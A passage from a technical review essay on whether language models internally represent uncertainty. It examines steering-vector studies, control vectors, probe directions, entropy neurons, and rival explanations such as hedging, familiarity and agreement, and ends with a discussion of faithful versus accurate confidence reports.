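In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. Researchers often compare the directions of two behaviours' steering vectors to guess whether steering one will affect the other. That comparison gives the same result whichever behaviour they steer, so it must be wrong about one of the two effects in each opposite-sign pair. In the three models,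 it explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

Ong and colleagues then tried to forecast side effects without steering. From ordinary, unsteered text, they learned a linear map $W$ from activations at the steered layer to activations a few layers later, and a probe $r_j$ for each behaviour $j$. Their forecast for the effect of steering with vector $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ is

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j.$$

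The map estimates what the added vector becomes by the later layer, and the probe estimates whether the result looks like more or less of the behaviour. For the tenth of effects with the largest forecasts, the forecast direction was right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. The forecasts were worse at identifying the largest effects than knowing which behaviours are easily disturbed in general.

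Such a forecast can help a researcher choose which side effects to look for first, but it is too inaccurate to replace measuring them. The measurements also depend on the judge model. When a person rated replies for 15 of the behaviours, that person's ranking agreed with the judge model's closely enough to meet the study's standard on only four.

Side effects also tend to grow with the intended effect. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of controlling a model on 15 measures. In two Gemma models, any steering method that made the model express a requested concept more strongly than a tailored prompt did also caused more side effects overall. The setting that changes confidence the most is therefore likely to be the hardest to interpret.

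### Checks that pass until conditions change

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of specificity. Steering has *general* specificity if it preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, *control* specificity if it preserves behaviour closely related to the target, and *robustness* specificity if it still preserves that related behaviour when conditions change.

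In one example, Goyal and Daumé steered models to answer questions from a supplied passage when it contradicted what they had learned in training. For general specificity, they tested fluency, general knowledge and mathematics. For control specificity, they removed the passage and checked that the models could still answer from memory. For robustness specificity, they supplied a distracting passage and checked whether the models still gave the answer they had learned.

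Steering had the intended effect, and the models largely passed the first two checks, but distracting passages misled them more often than they had without steering. Goyal and Daumé found the same pattern in a second application, even when they designed the steering to protect the related behaviour. None of the twelve earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed included a robustness check.

Yang and colleagues found something similar when they switched from English prompts to four other languages. In the smaller Gemma model, a vector computed by subtracting averages made the model express the requested concept about as much as it did in English, but the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58 points on a two-point scale.

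Suppose a vector is meant to lower confidence on questions the model cannot answer. The general check would test whether the model still writes fluently and does mathematics as well as before. The control check would test whether it still gives the same answers and remains confident about facts it knows. The robustness check would repeat the control check with reworded prompts or irrelevant text before the question. Kumaran and colleagues repeated their patching experiment under other conditions to see whether the intended effect carried over, but those repeats did not test whether the model's other behavior stayed the same.

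### Choosing a control vector

If a vector computed from labelled examples changes a model's behaviour, researchers need to know how much an arbitrary vector would have changed it. The usual control is a random vector of equal length. A stricter control uses the same examples but shuffles their labels, so the "high-confidence" and "low-confidence" groups each contain a random mix of both. The resulting vector still comes from differences between real activations, but it should no longer encode confidence.

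Researchers can also match vectors on how much they disturb the model. They run neutral sentences through the model with and without the vector and compare its predictions for the next token. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_v p_0(v) \ln \frac{p_0(v)}{p_T(v)},$$

where $p_0(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ without steering and $p_T(v)$ its probability with steering. The divergence is zero if nothing changes. If two tokens each have a probability of 50% and steering moves them to 53% and 47%, it is about 0.002 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Sadeghi and Becker compared vectors at roughly this level of disturbance, averaged over 200 neutral sentences.

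An invented example shows why equal length is a weak control. Suppose a model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, but the later layers respond to only 41 of them. A random vector of length 1 spreads evenly over all the dimensions, so about 1% of its squared length falls in those 41, and its length there is about 0.10. A learned vector, also of length 1, comes from differences between real activations, which may lie mostly in the dimensions the later layers respond to. If half its squared length falls there, its length there is 0.71.

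Now suppose the learned vector contains no information about uncertainty, and that any disturbance in the sensitive dimensions raises abstention by 40 percentage points per unit of length. The learned vector raises abstention by 28 points and the random one by 4. A researcher would conclude that the learned direction represents uncertainty, when it only disturbs the model more. For small pushes, KL divergence grows with the square of the strength, so the learned vector's divergence is about 50 times the random vector's. To match it, the researcher must make the random vector seven times as long, and it then raises abstention by 28 points, the same as the learned vector.

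Raj used all three controls at 109 combinations of model, behaviour and steering strength. The learned vectors shifted the probability of the intended behaviour by an average of 12.4 percentage points, compared with close to zero for each control. In a small test by Ong and colleagues, random vectors changed the judge's scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. General disruption therefore explains little of the steering in these two studies. Disruption could matter more for confidence, because a model that has lost access to its knowledge should become less confident.

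Kumaran reported no random control for the two abstention experiments. A random vector matched on KL divergence would be a more convincing control than one of equal length. The match would still be imperfect, because two vectors can disturb neutral sentences equally but trivia questions by different amounts. Lengthening a random vector may also push activations further outside their natural range. These controls can show only that the direction matters, not whether it encodes uncertainty or a preference for option 5.

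### Why the best probe may steer badly

Researchers often train a probe to find a direction and then steer the model along it. Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the direction that best detects a property is also the best one for changing it. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

The activations for true and false answers can be pictured as two clouds of points. The *mean difference* is the line from the centre of one to the centre of the other. It is often a poor probe, because both clouds may be very wide along that line and overlap. A good probe gives less weight to directions in which the clouds are wide and more to those in which they are narrow, even if the centres are close together there.

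For example, suppose an activation has two numbers. The two groups' averages differ by 3 on the first number and by 1 on the second. Within each group, the first number has a variance of 9 and the second 0.25. If the numbers are independent and normally distributed, a probe along the mean difference has an AUROC of 0.78. The best probe weights each number by its mean difference divided by its variance, which gives weights of 0.33 and 4. It relies almost entirely on the second number and reaches an AUROC of 0.94.

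Steering along the best probe's direction mostly changes the second number. A step of length 1 moves the activation only 0.39 units along the line between the two centres. If the model's behaviour depends on movement along that line, the best probe's direction is less effective for steering than the direction of the line itself.

Sadeghi and Becker varied the direction smoothly between these extremes:

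$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu.$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference, $\Sigma_W$ describes the spread of the activations within each group, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The formula corrects strongly for the spread when $\lambda$ is small and returns the mean difference when $\lambda$ is very large. They tested 14 directions in each model and measured the steering effects at equal KL divergence, so that a direction could not appear more effective just by disturbing the model more.

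The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with directions closer to the mean difference. In Gemma, the mean difference for truthfulness had an AUROC of only 0.60 but still steered the model, so a direction can change a property even when it is nearly useless for detecting it.

The researchers repeated the comparison at ten layers in each of the three models for both properties. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. The researchers also compared the range of steering directions whose scores were indistinguishable from the best with the equivalent range for probes. These ranges overlapped in four of the 59 cases, so 55 show a clear separation. The exception among the 60 was an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer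 truthfulness. The 60 results are far from independent because they come from only three models and two properties.

The choice of direction mattered much more in some cases than in others. For truthfulness, a direction near the best probe had only 21–64% of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two worked better than either. Part of the in-between direction's advantage came from using different texts for probing and steering, and the advantage disappeared in two of the three models when the texts matched.

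A failed attempt to steer along a probe's direction is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use the information. The negative results from *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* and from Jayabahu's lying Gemma model were both failures of this type. The problem is smaller for Kumaran and colleagues, who steered mainly with differences between averages. It may also be smaller for uncertainty than for truthfulness. When Sadeghi and Becker tested a direction for "unknown", the best probe had 73–100% of the effect of the difference between averages.

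### Steering towards "unknown"

For that test, the researchers used 4,000 questions from PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure. The prompt allowed the models to reply "I don't know". Each model gave its most probable answer and five sampled ones. The vector was the difference between the average activation for questions where none of the six answers was correct and the average for questions where at least one was.

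The researchers then divided the wrong answers by how consistently the model gave them. A wrong answer was an *uncertain error* if at most two of the five samples repeated it, and a *confident error* if at least four did. Both groups excluded questions where any of the five samples was correct.

| Rise in abstention, in percentage points | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors, "unknown" vector | 44 | 30 | 18 |
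| Confident errors, "unknown" vector | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answers, "unknown" vector | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Uncertain errors, random vector with equal KL divergence | 7 | 9 | 1 |

The "unknown" vector raised abstention on uncertain errors far more than the random vector did, so its direction matters. It also changed uncertain errors much more than confident ones. An equal push on every question would produce the same difference, so this result doesn't show that the vector acts selectively on uncertainty.

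The reason is that the same change in log-odds moves a probability less when it is near 0% or 100%. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises 95% only to 98%. In the PopQA experiment, the model gave the most probable reply. Suppose it is choosing between one wrong answer and "I don't know". If "I don't know" has a probability of 38%, adding 1 to its log-odds raises this to 62%, and the model abstains. If the probability starts at 5%, the same change raises it only to 13%, and the model still gives the wrong answer.

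The definitions of the two groups add to the difference. On an uncertain error, the model could already have replied "I don't know" in three of its five samples, so a small push would be enough to make it abstain. On a confident error, it could have abstained in at most one sample.

Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge the problem, and their results confirm it. At every strength they tested, random vectors also changed uncertain errors more than confident ones. Confident errors began to change only under interventions that also made the model withhold correct answers. In Llama, the strongest intervention raised abstention by 40 points on confident errors and by 33 points on correct answers.

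The vector itself may also largely reflect abstention. The models had already abstained on 68–92% of the questions with no correct answer, so the vector mainly separates questions a model declines from questions it answers correctly. Kumaran's option 5 has a similar circularity problem.

The same caution applies to the slight rise in accuracy when Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B towards abstaining. If steering only added a constant to the score for abstaining, the model would first abstain on questions where its best answer had scored just above abstaining. Those answers are more often wrong, so accuracy would rise even if the vector were unrelated to confidence.

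A fairer test would compare changes in the log-odds of abstaining instead of the abstention rate. If the log-odds rose equally for uncertain and confident errors, the vector would be promoting abstention regardless of the model's uncertainty. If they rose more for uncertain errors, and a random vector matched on KL divergence did not produce the same difference, that would be evidence that the intervention's effect depends on the model's uncertainty.

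### Ease of steering as a measure of uncertainty

The tendency that complicates the PopQA result can also be useful. If uncertain answers change under weaker pushes, then the weakest push that changes an answer should indicate how uncertain the model was. Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, turned this into a measurement, which they call the causal robustness margin:

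$$\alpha^* = \min |\alpha| \ \text{ such that the steered answer differs in meaning from the original.}$$

They used a recent technique, the Jacobian lens, to identify the word a model seemed most ready to say just before it answered. They then steered the model towards and away from that word across the last ten layers. They increased the steering strength in steps of 1% of the activation's length, stopping when the answer changed or the strength reached 50%.

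On TriviaQA, changing Llama's correct answers took an average push of 15%, compared with 5% for its wrong ones. Across three models and five sets of questions, the size of the push needed, or margin, separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.75. The margin also tended to be larger when the model's sampled answers agreed and its token probabilities were concentrated on few options. After models were trained on new facts, their margins grew for the questions they had learned to answer correctly.

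The results on TruthfulQA, which invites common misconceptions, fit the idea that the margin follows confidence more than correctness. Changing a wrong answer there took an average push of 11–14%, compared with 2–8% on the other four sets, as one would expect if the model is confident in the misconceptions. The AUROC was only about 0.57.

None of this requires the model to represent its uncertainty. An answer with a large margin over its competitors is harder to change because the intervention has a larger gap to close. An engineer can measure a beam's stiffness by seeing how far it bends under a load, but the beam contains no estimate of its own stiffness. Likewise, a researcher can use the margin to measure how firmly a model holds an answer, even if no part of the model keeps track of that.

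## Could steering results be explained without a representation of uncertainty?

A vector that lowers a model's stated confidence and passes every check for side effects has changed something specific, but not necessarily an estimate of uncertainty. Several other things inside a model could affect confidence ratings and abstention in the same way, and researchers have some direct evidence for each.

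### Flattening the output

Dividing every token's score by the same constant greater than 1 makes the probabilities more even but keeps their order. Kumaran and colleagues did this when they calibrated GPT-4o's confidence. If a model did something similar internally, its log-probabilities would make it look less confident, whether or not it had estimated its own uncertainty.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how some neurons in a model's last layer do this. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the activation, scaled by how active the neuron is. These *entropy neurons* add unusually long vectors that hardly change any token's score relative to the others. Training penalises large weights, so these vectors should have shrunk unless they did something useful.

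They work through layer normalisation, which rescales the activation before the model computes its scores. Leaving out some learned constants, the step is

$$\text{LN}(h) = \frac{h - m}{s},$$

where $m$ is the average of the numbers in the activation $h$ and $s$ is their standard deviation. This gives every activation about the same length. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, a matrix then converts the 768 numbers of the activation into 50,257 scores, and about a dozen directions in the activation have almost no effect on the result. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions. They make the activation longer, normalisation shrinks it back, and the part that determines the scores shrinks with it.

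For example, suppose the part that determines the scores has length 3, and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length is then 5, so after normalisation the part that determines the scores is only 60% as long as it would have been. A gap of 2 between the top two scores falls to 1.2. If all other tokens have negligible probability, the top token's probability drops from 88% to 77%.

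To test this explanation, the researchers replaced each neuron's activity with its average, both with $s$ free to change and with $s$ held fixed. Holding $s$ fixed made no significant difference for ordinary neurons. For entropy neurons, changes in $s$ accounted for about 80% of the effect in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed layer normalisation from GPT-2 and briefly retrained the model to repair the damage. In the medium-sized version, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons then had no effect. The model also became overconfident, with the average entropy of its predictions falling from 2.86 to 2.53 and its calibration error rising from about 0.02 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the loss of these neurons explains only part of the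 change.

A model can regulate its confidence in this way without representing it. When a passage of 100 tokens appears twice in a row, GPT-2 Small predicts the second copy very confidently, and one entropy neuron lowers that confidence. When the researchers fixed the neuron's activation at its earlier average, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. Disabling the attention heads that detect repetition made the neuron less active, so here it responds at least partly to a cue that the text is repeating.

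An entropy neuron could make a model usefully cautious by responding to only a crude cue. Similarly, a weather forecaster whose forecasts have been too extreme could improve them by moving every one towards 50%, without learning anything about tomorrow's weather. The neuron would be better evidence of represented uncertainty if its activity tracked uncertainty from many different sources. Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that they had no precise definition of confidence and used entropy as a rough proxy.

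It is also unclear how much these neurons explain in modern assistants. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, in both. It concludes that these neurons can't account for the difference in confidence between the two. But training could have changed what activates the neurons, so their activity may differ even though their weights are similar.

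The steering results differ from what flattening would produce. In the abstention study by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B always chose the option with the highest probability. Flattening cannot change which option that is, so it alone could not have made the model abstain more often. On a rating scale, flattening should pull the average towards the middle, so it would lower a rating of 95% but raise a rating of 5%. Because entropy neurons act in the last layer, their activity at the post-answer position affects only the next token, not a rating that the model gives many tokens later.

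One remaining alternative explanation involves *token frequency neurons*, which Stolfo and colleagues also found. These neurons move predictions towards or away from how common each token is in general, which can change the order of the options. If "Almost certain" used more common words than "No chance", such a neuron could shift ratings without any estimate of confidence. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with arbitrary letters for the confidence classes, shuffled between trials.

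### A general axis of agreement

A steering vector that made a model more agreeable in general would raise its confidence ratings, because choosing "Almost certain" over "No chance" also means endorsing the answer instead of rejecting it.

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found a vector of roughly this kind in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They asked the model to support or oppose 175 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the model's activations varied most. At layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26% of the variation, and an activation's position along it correlated at 0.89 with the model's verdict.

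Steering along the same direction also changed judgments unrelated to values. It affected whether the model called news headlines positive or negative, and it changed the model's preference between "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". When the model had to reason before answering, steering changed its reasoning too. For example, the model defended the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" alphabetically by writing that "i" comes before "h". Lu and colleagues call this direction the valence-assent axis because it combines what the model treats as good with what it accepts as true.

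Positions on this axis had a correlation of 0.995 with positions on a separate axis for simple truths about the alphabet, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. True and false statements form two groups, and positions along any two directions that separate the groups well will be highly correlated. For example, if two directions are perpendicular, the groups' averages differ by ten within-group standard deviations on each, and the variation within the groups is independent, the correlation is still 0.96. The steering results are better evidence that the judgments share something.

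For a single claim, agreement and confidence are hard to distinguish. A model's confidence that "Paris" is correct is much the same as how strongly it agrees with "The answer is Paris." They differ when a model is sure that a claim is *false*, because it should then be confident in its judgment but low in agreement. In the Qwen model, a second, smaller direction seemed to vary with the strength of a judgment, whether the model agreed or disagreed with the claim. That direction would be the more natural candidate for confidence.

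Two fairly easy experiments could distinguish these accounts. Researchers could ask the model how likely its answer is to be *wrong*. Steering towards high confidence should lower that rating, while steering towards agreement should raise it or have an unclear effect. They could also check whether a confidence vector makes the model judge news headlines more favourably, which a change in the model's estimate of its own accuracy would not be expected to do.

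Steering might change a model's tendency to agree rather than its confidence, and the existing evidence on this is mixed. When Gemma marked its answers "Y" or "N", "Y" expressed both agreement and confidence, so those experiments cannot separate the two. In the abstention study, the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, so steering towards disagreement could have made the model reject all four answers and abstain. Agreement explains delegation in Llama-3.3-70B less well, since passing a question on doesn't involve rejecting an answer.

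### Correctness instead of confidence

A model might also encode that an answer is wrong without using that information in its confidence. *The Confidence Manifold* provides the best evidence for such a signal. The researchers gave models both a right and a wrong answer to each TruthfulQA question, so a probe couldn't separate the two by topic or difficulty. Probes at the last token of the answer distinguished right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 models, from GPT-2 to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

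Measures based on the models' outputs did much worse than the probes on these questions. In four of the models, token entropy, semantic entropy and asking the model whether the answer was true scored between 0.44 and 0.64, while the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.94. The gap disappeared on ordinary questions. On three other datasets, Qwen2-7B's own judgment of whether an answer was true scored 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as a classifier using its activations.

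This pattern suggests that the probes do not measure confidence, which should be high when the model believes a myth. *The Confidence Manifold* defines confidence as "the model's internal representation of correctness", which differs from the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right.

The researchers then steered Qwen2-7B along the probe's direction while it answered 617 new TruthfulQA questions. Steering away from "correct" raised the error rate from 56% to 61%, and steering towards it lowered the rate to 52%. The difference between the two was 9.1 percentage points, or about 56 questions. Steering with random vectors of the same length changed the error rate by 0.8 points, and steering perpendicular to the probe's direction changed it by 0.3 points. Across six models, the difference between steering away from "correct" and towards it ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points.

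Steering along this direction changes the model's answers, which a pure confidence signal should not do. However, the direction may not represent correctness in general. The right answer to a TruthfulQA question often denies a popular belief, so making the model more sceptical would also reduce errors on that dataset. The probes' poor transfer to other datasets is consistent with this explanation.

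*The Confidence Manifold* also reports that a probe could detect correctness no better than chance once the direction was erased, and concludes that the direction is necessary. But this does not show that the model's answers depend on the direction. To show that, researchers would need to erase it while the model writes and count the additional errors.

*Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) reports a very different result for diffusion language models. Instead of writing from left to right, these models start with a blank answer and fill it in over several steps, completing the most certain positions first. Adding typing errors to school maths problems reduced the accuracy of one such model, LLaDA 8B, from 56% to 37%, but its average confidence barely changed, from 98.8% to 98.2%. The AUROC of that confidence fell from 0.67 to 0.58.

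The activations contained more information about correctness than the reported confidence did. A probe on the answer tokens distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72. A probe given only the problem reached 0.65, so part of the signal concerned the answer and not just the difficulty of the problem.

To test whether the model used this signal, Yadav and colleagues shifted the activations along the probe's direction by up to four units either way, where one unit changes the probe's log-odds by 1. Each unit towards "correct" *lowered* the log-probability of the model's existing answer by 0.0016, so the answer's probability changed by only about 1.3% of its value over the full eight-unit range. Random vectors of equal length had a smaller effect in the opposite direction.

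The effect was similar for right and wrong answers, and steering did not make the correct answer more likely. When the researchers had the model generate new answers under steering, accuracy did not reliably change. They call the direction a causal handle on confidence, but that description is stronger than the evidence supports. The effect is tiny, and steering towards "correct" made the model less committed to its answer, whereas increasing a confidence signal should have made it more committed.

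The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Someone who believes a myth may also have come across the correction, so a small push could change their answer. A model that has misread a maths problem would have to reread it and redo the calculation. Both teams also steered along directions from trained probes, and Sadeghi and Becker found such directions to be poor at changing behaviour. The weak effect in LLaDA therefore does not prove that the model does not use the signal.

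Steering along a correctness direction should change accuracy, while a confidence direction should change confidence ratings even when the answer stays the same. Correctness also poorly explains Kumaran's results in Gemma 4 31B, where activations just after the answer predicted abstention far better than they predicted correctness.

### A habit of hedging

People can sound unsure without being unsure, and a model can learn to do the same from its training text. A steering vector that made a model say "perhaps" more often would make it sound less confident, even if the model's estimate of its own accuracy didn't change or it had no such estimate.

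Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, isolated a vector for verbal uncertainty in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They defined verbal uncertainty as the doubt a listener would hear in an answer, so "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" has more of it than "Bournemouth". They used a larger model to score the answers for verbal uncertainty. They then averaged the activations at the end of the questions whose answers scored highest and subtracted the average for those whose answers scored lowest.

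Adding this vector made answers more hesitant, and subtracting it made them more assertive. Vectors from three sets of trivia questions pointed in similar directions, and the vector from one set worked on the other two.

Hedging did not closely follow the models' uncertainty as measured by semantic entropy. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between the two was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA. The PopQA figure exaggerates the mismatch because the model declined 43% of those questions. When every sample is "I don't know", semantic entropy is zero, which indicates certainty, even though the reply expresses as much doubt as possible. Llama-3.1-70B declined far fewer questions, and its correlations were between 0.49 and 0.71.

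Ji and colleagues used the hedging vector to make models hedge more when their sampled answers disagreed. For Llama-3.1-8B on NQ-Open, this reduced confident wrong answers from 40.2% to 26.2% of all replies. Random vectors of the same strength produced more than a third of that drop, reducing confident wrong answers to 35.2%. But they hardly changed how hesitant the wrong answers sounded (from 0.37 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1), while the hedging vector raised this to 0.54. The hedging vector therefore affects hedging specifically, although some of the drop in confident errors came from disturbing the model.

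However, the vector may also represent uncertainty. The researchers computed it from questions on which the models hedged, and models probably know less about those questions. A vector for uncertainty would therefore also differ between questions with hedged and unhedged answers, and it would also make answers more hesitant. To separate the explanations, researchers could apply the vector when the model answers a question it knows well, such as the capital of France, and check its behavior as well as its wording. A vector that only controls hedging should produce "I think it's Paris", but should not make the model delegate the question or refuse to bet on its answer.

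Replies with no room for hedging words provide a similar test. Kumaran's ten confidence classes are phrases expressing doubt or assurance, so a hedging vector could easily affect them, but it has less influence over a choice between two letters. Steering changed Gemma 4 31B's choice between showing its answer (A) and abstaining (B). A habit of writing "perhaps" does not explain this change, but a broader habit of caution might, since the hedging vector also raised Llama-3.1-8B's average rate of declining questions from 19% to 28%.

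### Recognising a familiar name

Familiarity is a more serious alternative explanation, because it can explain why a model declines to answer as well as how it words an answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for familiarity using sparse autoencoders, which break each activation into a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Researchers can often match one of these vectors to a recognisable concept.

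The researchers asked two Gemma 2 models, with two and nine billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if a model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some dictionary entries were active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones. The entry that best identified unknown names did so in all four categories, and it was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a film called "20 Angry Men".

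Strengthening this entry made the smaller model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also declined questions about famous players. Removing the corresponding direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. The researchers found the entry in the version of the model that had not been trained as an assistant, so later training probably connected an existing signal to refusals.

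These results fit a simple rule of declining when the name is unfamiliar, which needs no estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct. They fit less well with a model that declines by default and answers only when it recognises the name. In that case, strengthening the entry for *known* names should have sharply reduced refusals, but it reduced them only slightly.

The steering was also extremely strong, with added vectors about twice as long as a typical activation, compared with 6–15% of that length in the Gemma 3 studies. Ten random dictionary entries at the same strength served as a control, but it is hard to know how closely the effect of such large vectors resembles normal processing. The effects were weaker in the nine-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

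Ferrando and colleagues also found a way the vector could cause refusals without acting on any judgment about knowledge. Some attention heads retrieve facts by reading from the position of the name. Strengthening the "unknown" entry reduced their attention to the name, even for names the model knew. The model may have refused because steering kept it from retrieving the facts.

The same study looked for a signal that predicted errors just before the model answered, leaving out questions the model declined. One dictionary entry separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary text in which someone else describes missing information about the world, such as a news report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". The model may use one concept of "unknown" for both its own uncertainty and other people's, or the entry may track a topic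 that happens to resemble the model's own ignorance.

Researchers could separate familiarity from uncertainty by asking different questions about the same person. A model may correctly answer which team a famous player joined but not which primary school the player attended. A signal that reflects only familiarity with the player should be the same for both questions, and steering along it should affect them similarly. An estimate of uncertainty should be higher for the question about the school.

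Familiarity cannot fully explain confidence. It has little to do with simple arithmetic, and Kadavath's retrained model became more confident about the rodeo question when an article supplied the answer. But familiarity is still a good explanation of the steering results on trivia. Even the swap experiment does not rule it out, because its high-confidence donors probably had more familiar subjects.

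### When recall and uncertainty share the same parts

These tests would be easier if a model computed its uncertainty in one place and retrieved facts in another. *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found evidence against this separation in eight models, using five datasets that mostly required factual recall. The study used causal tracing (a form of activation patching) and zero-ablation (setting a component's output to zero). Both methods indicated that the parts of the network responsible for accurate answers also produce the model's uncertainty.

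An intervention that lowers both a model's accuracy and its confidence is difficult to interpret. Suppose a layer retrieves the author of a novel, and ablating that layer has this effect. The model's confidence may have depended on the strength of the retrieved name, as we would expect of first-order confidence. The layer may instead have held a separate estimate of confidence, which the ablation also removed. Or a later layer may have correctly detected that the answer had little support. All three explanations predict the same drop in accuracy and confidence.

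Lak's experiment on rats was easier to interpret because the evidence about the smell did not depend on the brain region the researchers silenced. Silencing it disrupted the rats' confidence but left their accuracy intact. If a model's recall and uncertainty depend on the same layers, ablating a whole layer cannot disrupt its confidence without also affecting its accuracy.

Finer interventions might separate a model's confidence from its retrieval of the answer. A layer's activation has thousands of dimensions, so it can carry both signals in different directions. Researchers could remove a confidence direction and check that a probe for the answer's content still gives the same reading. They could also intervene after the model has written its answer, when the original retrieval is over, although later layers may retrieve the fact again to check the answer. Tasks that depend less on recall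 could also help, because the steps that produce the answer in a long calculation may be easier to separate from those that assess it.

### Telling the accounts apart

More than one of these accounts could be true. A vector derived from high-confidence and low-confidence answers will probably contain some familiarity, agreement and hedging, and these parts could affect different behaviours. Familiarity is the hardest to rule out for trivia questions, because a single familiarity signal could affect ratings, abstention and delegation much as an uncertainty signal would.

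| What steering may have changed | Prediction that differs from represented uncertainty | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of the output | The most probable option stays the same, and ratings move towards the middle of the scale | Contradicted by large changes in abstention |
| General agreement | The model gives higher ratings even when asked how likely its answer is to be wrong, and judges headlines more favourably | Untested for confidence vectors; fits "Y" or "N" judgments |
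| Correctness | The signal is low on myths the model believes, and steering changes accuracy | Fits the TruthfulQA results, but not the vectors for stated confidence |
| Hedging | Known facts sound doubtful, but the model still answers and does not delegate | Could explain verbal ratings; does not easily explain a choice between letters |
| Familiarity | Easy and obscure questions about the same name give the same signal | Fits most trivia results; does not explain arithmetic |
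| Access to facts | Accuracy falls along with confidence when the model has to answer again | Likely for the "unknown name" vector; hard to exclude where recall and uncertainty share layers |

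## What does this mean for honesty and calibration?

When a model states 90% confidence in a wrong answer, its activations may encode a much lower estimate of its chance of being right, or it may have no better estimate. In the second case, teaching it to report more honestly would not help, because it has no better estimate to report.

Suppose a model gives 1931 as the year of a minor novelist's first book, and it gets 30% of questions like this right. An accurate estimate of its chances is then 30%. A report is faithful if it matches the estimate, whether or not the estimate is accurate:

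| | Faithful report | Unfaithful report |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate estimate (30%)** | "Possibly 1931, but I'd put that at 30%." | "It was 1931. I'm 90% sure." |
| **Inaccurate estimate (90%)** | "It was 1931. I'm 90% sure." | "Possibly 1931, but I'd put that at 30%." |

Two of these answers are overconfident and identically worded. No measure of calibration can distinguish them, because it compares only the stated number with the outcome. If the model's internal estimate is accurate, the remedy is to make the report reflect it. If the estimate is wrong, the model needs more knowledge or a better way to judge what it knows, and a more faithful report would only repeat the mistake. The answer at the bottom right is calibrated by accident, since a model could give it after learning to hedge about every minor novelist.

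*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *factual* calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, from *faithful* calibration, the match between its stated confidence and its own confidence.

Steyvers and Peters suggest that models rarely express doubt because developers train them on human preferences, and people prefer answers that sound confident. This training could make a model's reports unfaithful by raising the confidence it states without changing any internal estimate. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that assistant models with three to nine billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a simple percentage.

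### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that overconfidence is a failure to read out information the model already has. They studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with seven or eight billion parameters, using maths problems, trivia questions, general knowledge questions and TruthfulQA.

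The researchers used three prompts. One asked only for an answer, another asked the model to rate its chances without solving the problem, and the third asked for both. With the answer-only prompt, they trained a probe to predict the share of 50 attempts that the model would get right. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual share. With the rating-only prompt, they trained another probe to predict the confidence the model would state.

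The probes for accuracy and stated confidence used almost perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar also found ten directions for each quantity instead of one. After they erased all ten accuracy directions, a probe for stated confidence kept 96–99% of its original fit.

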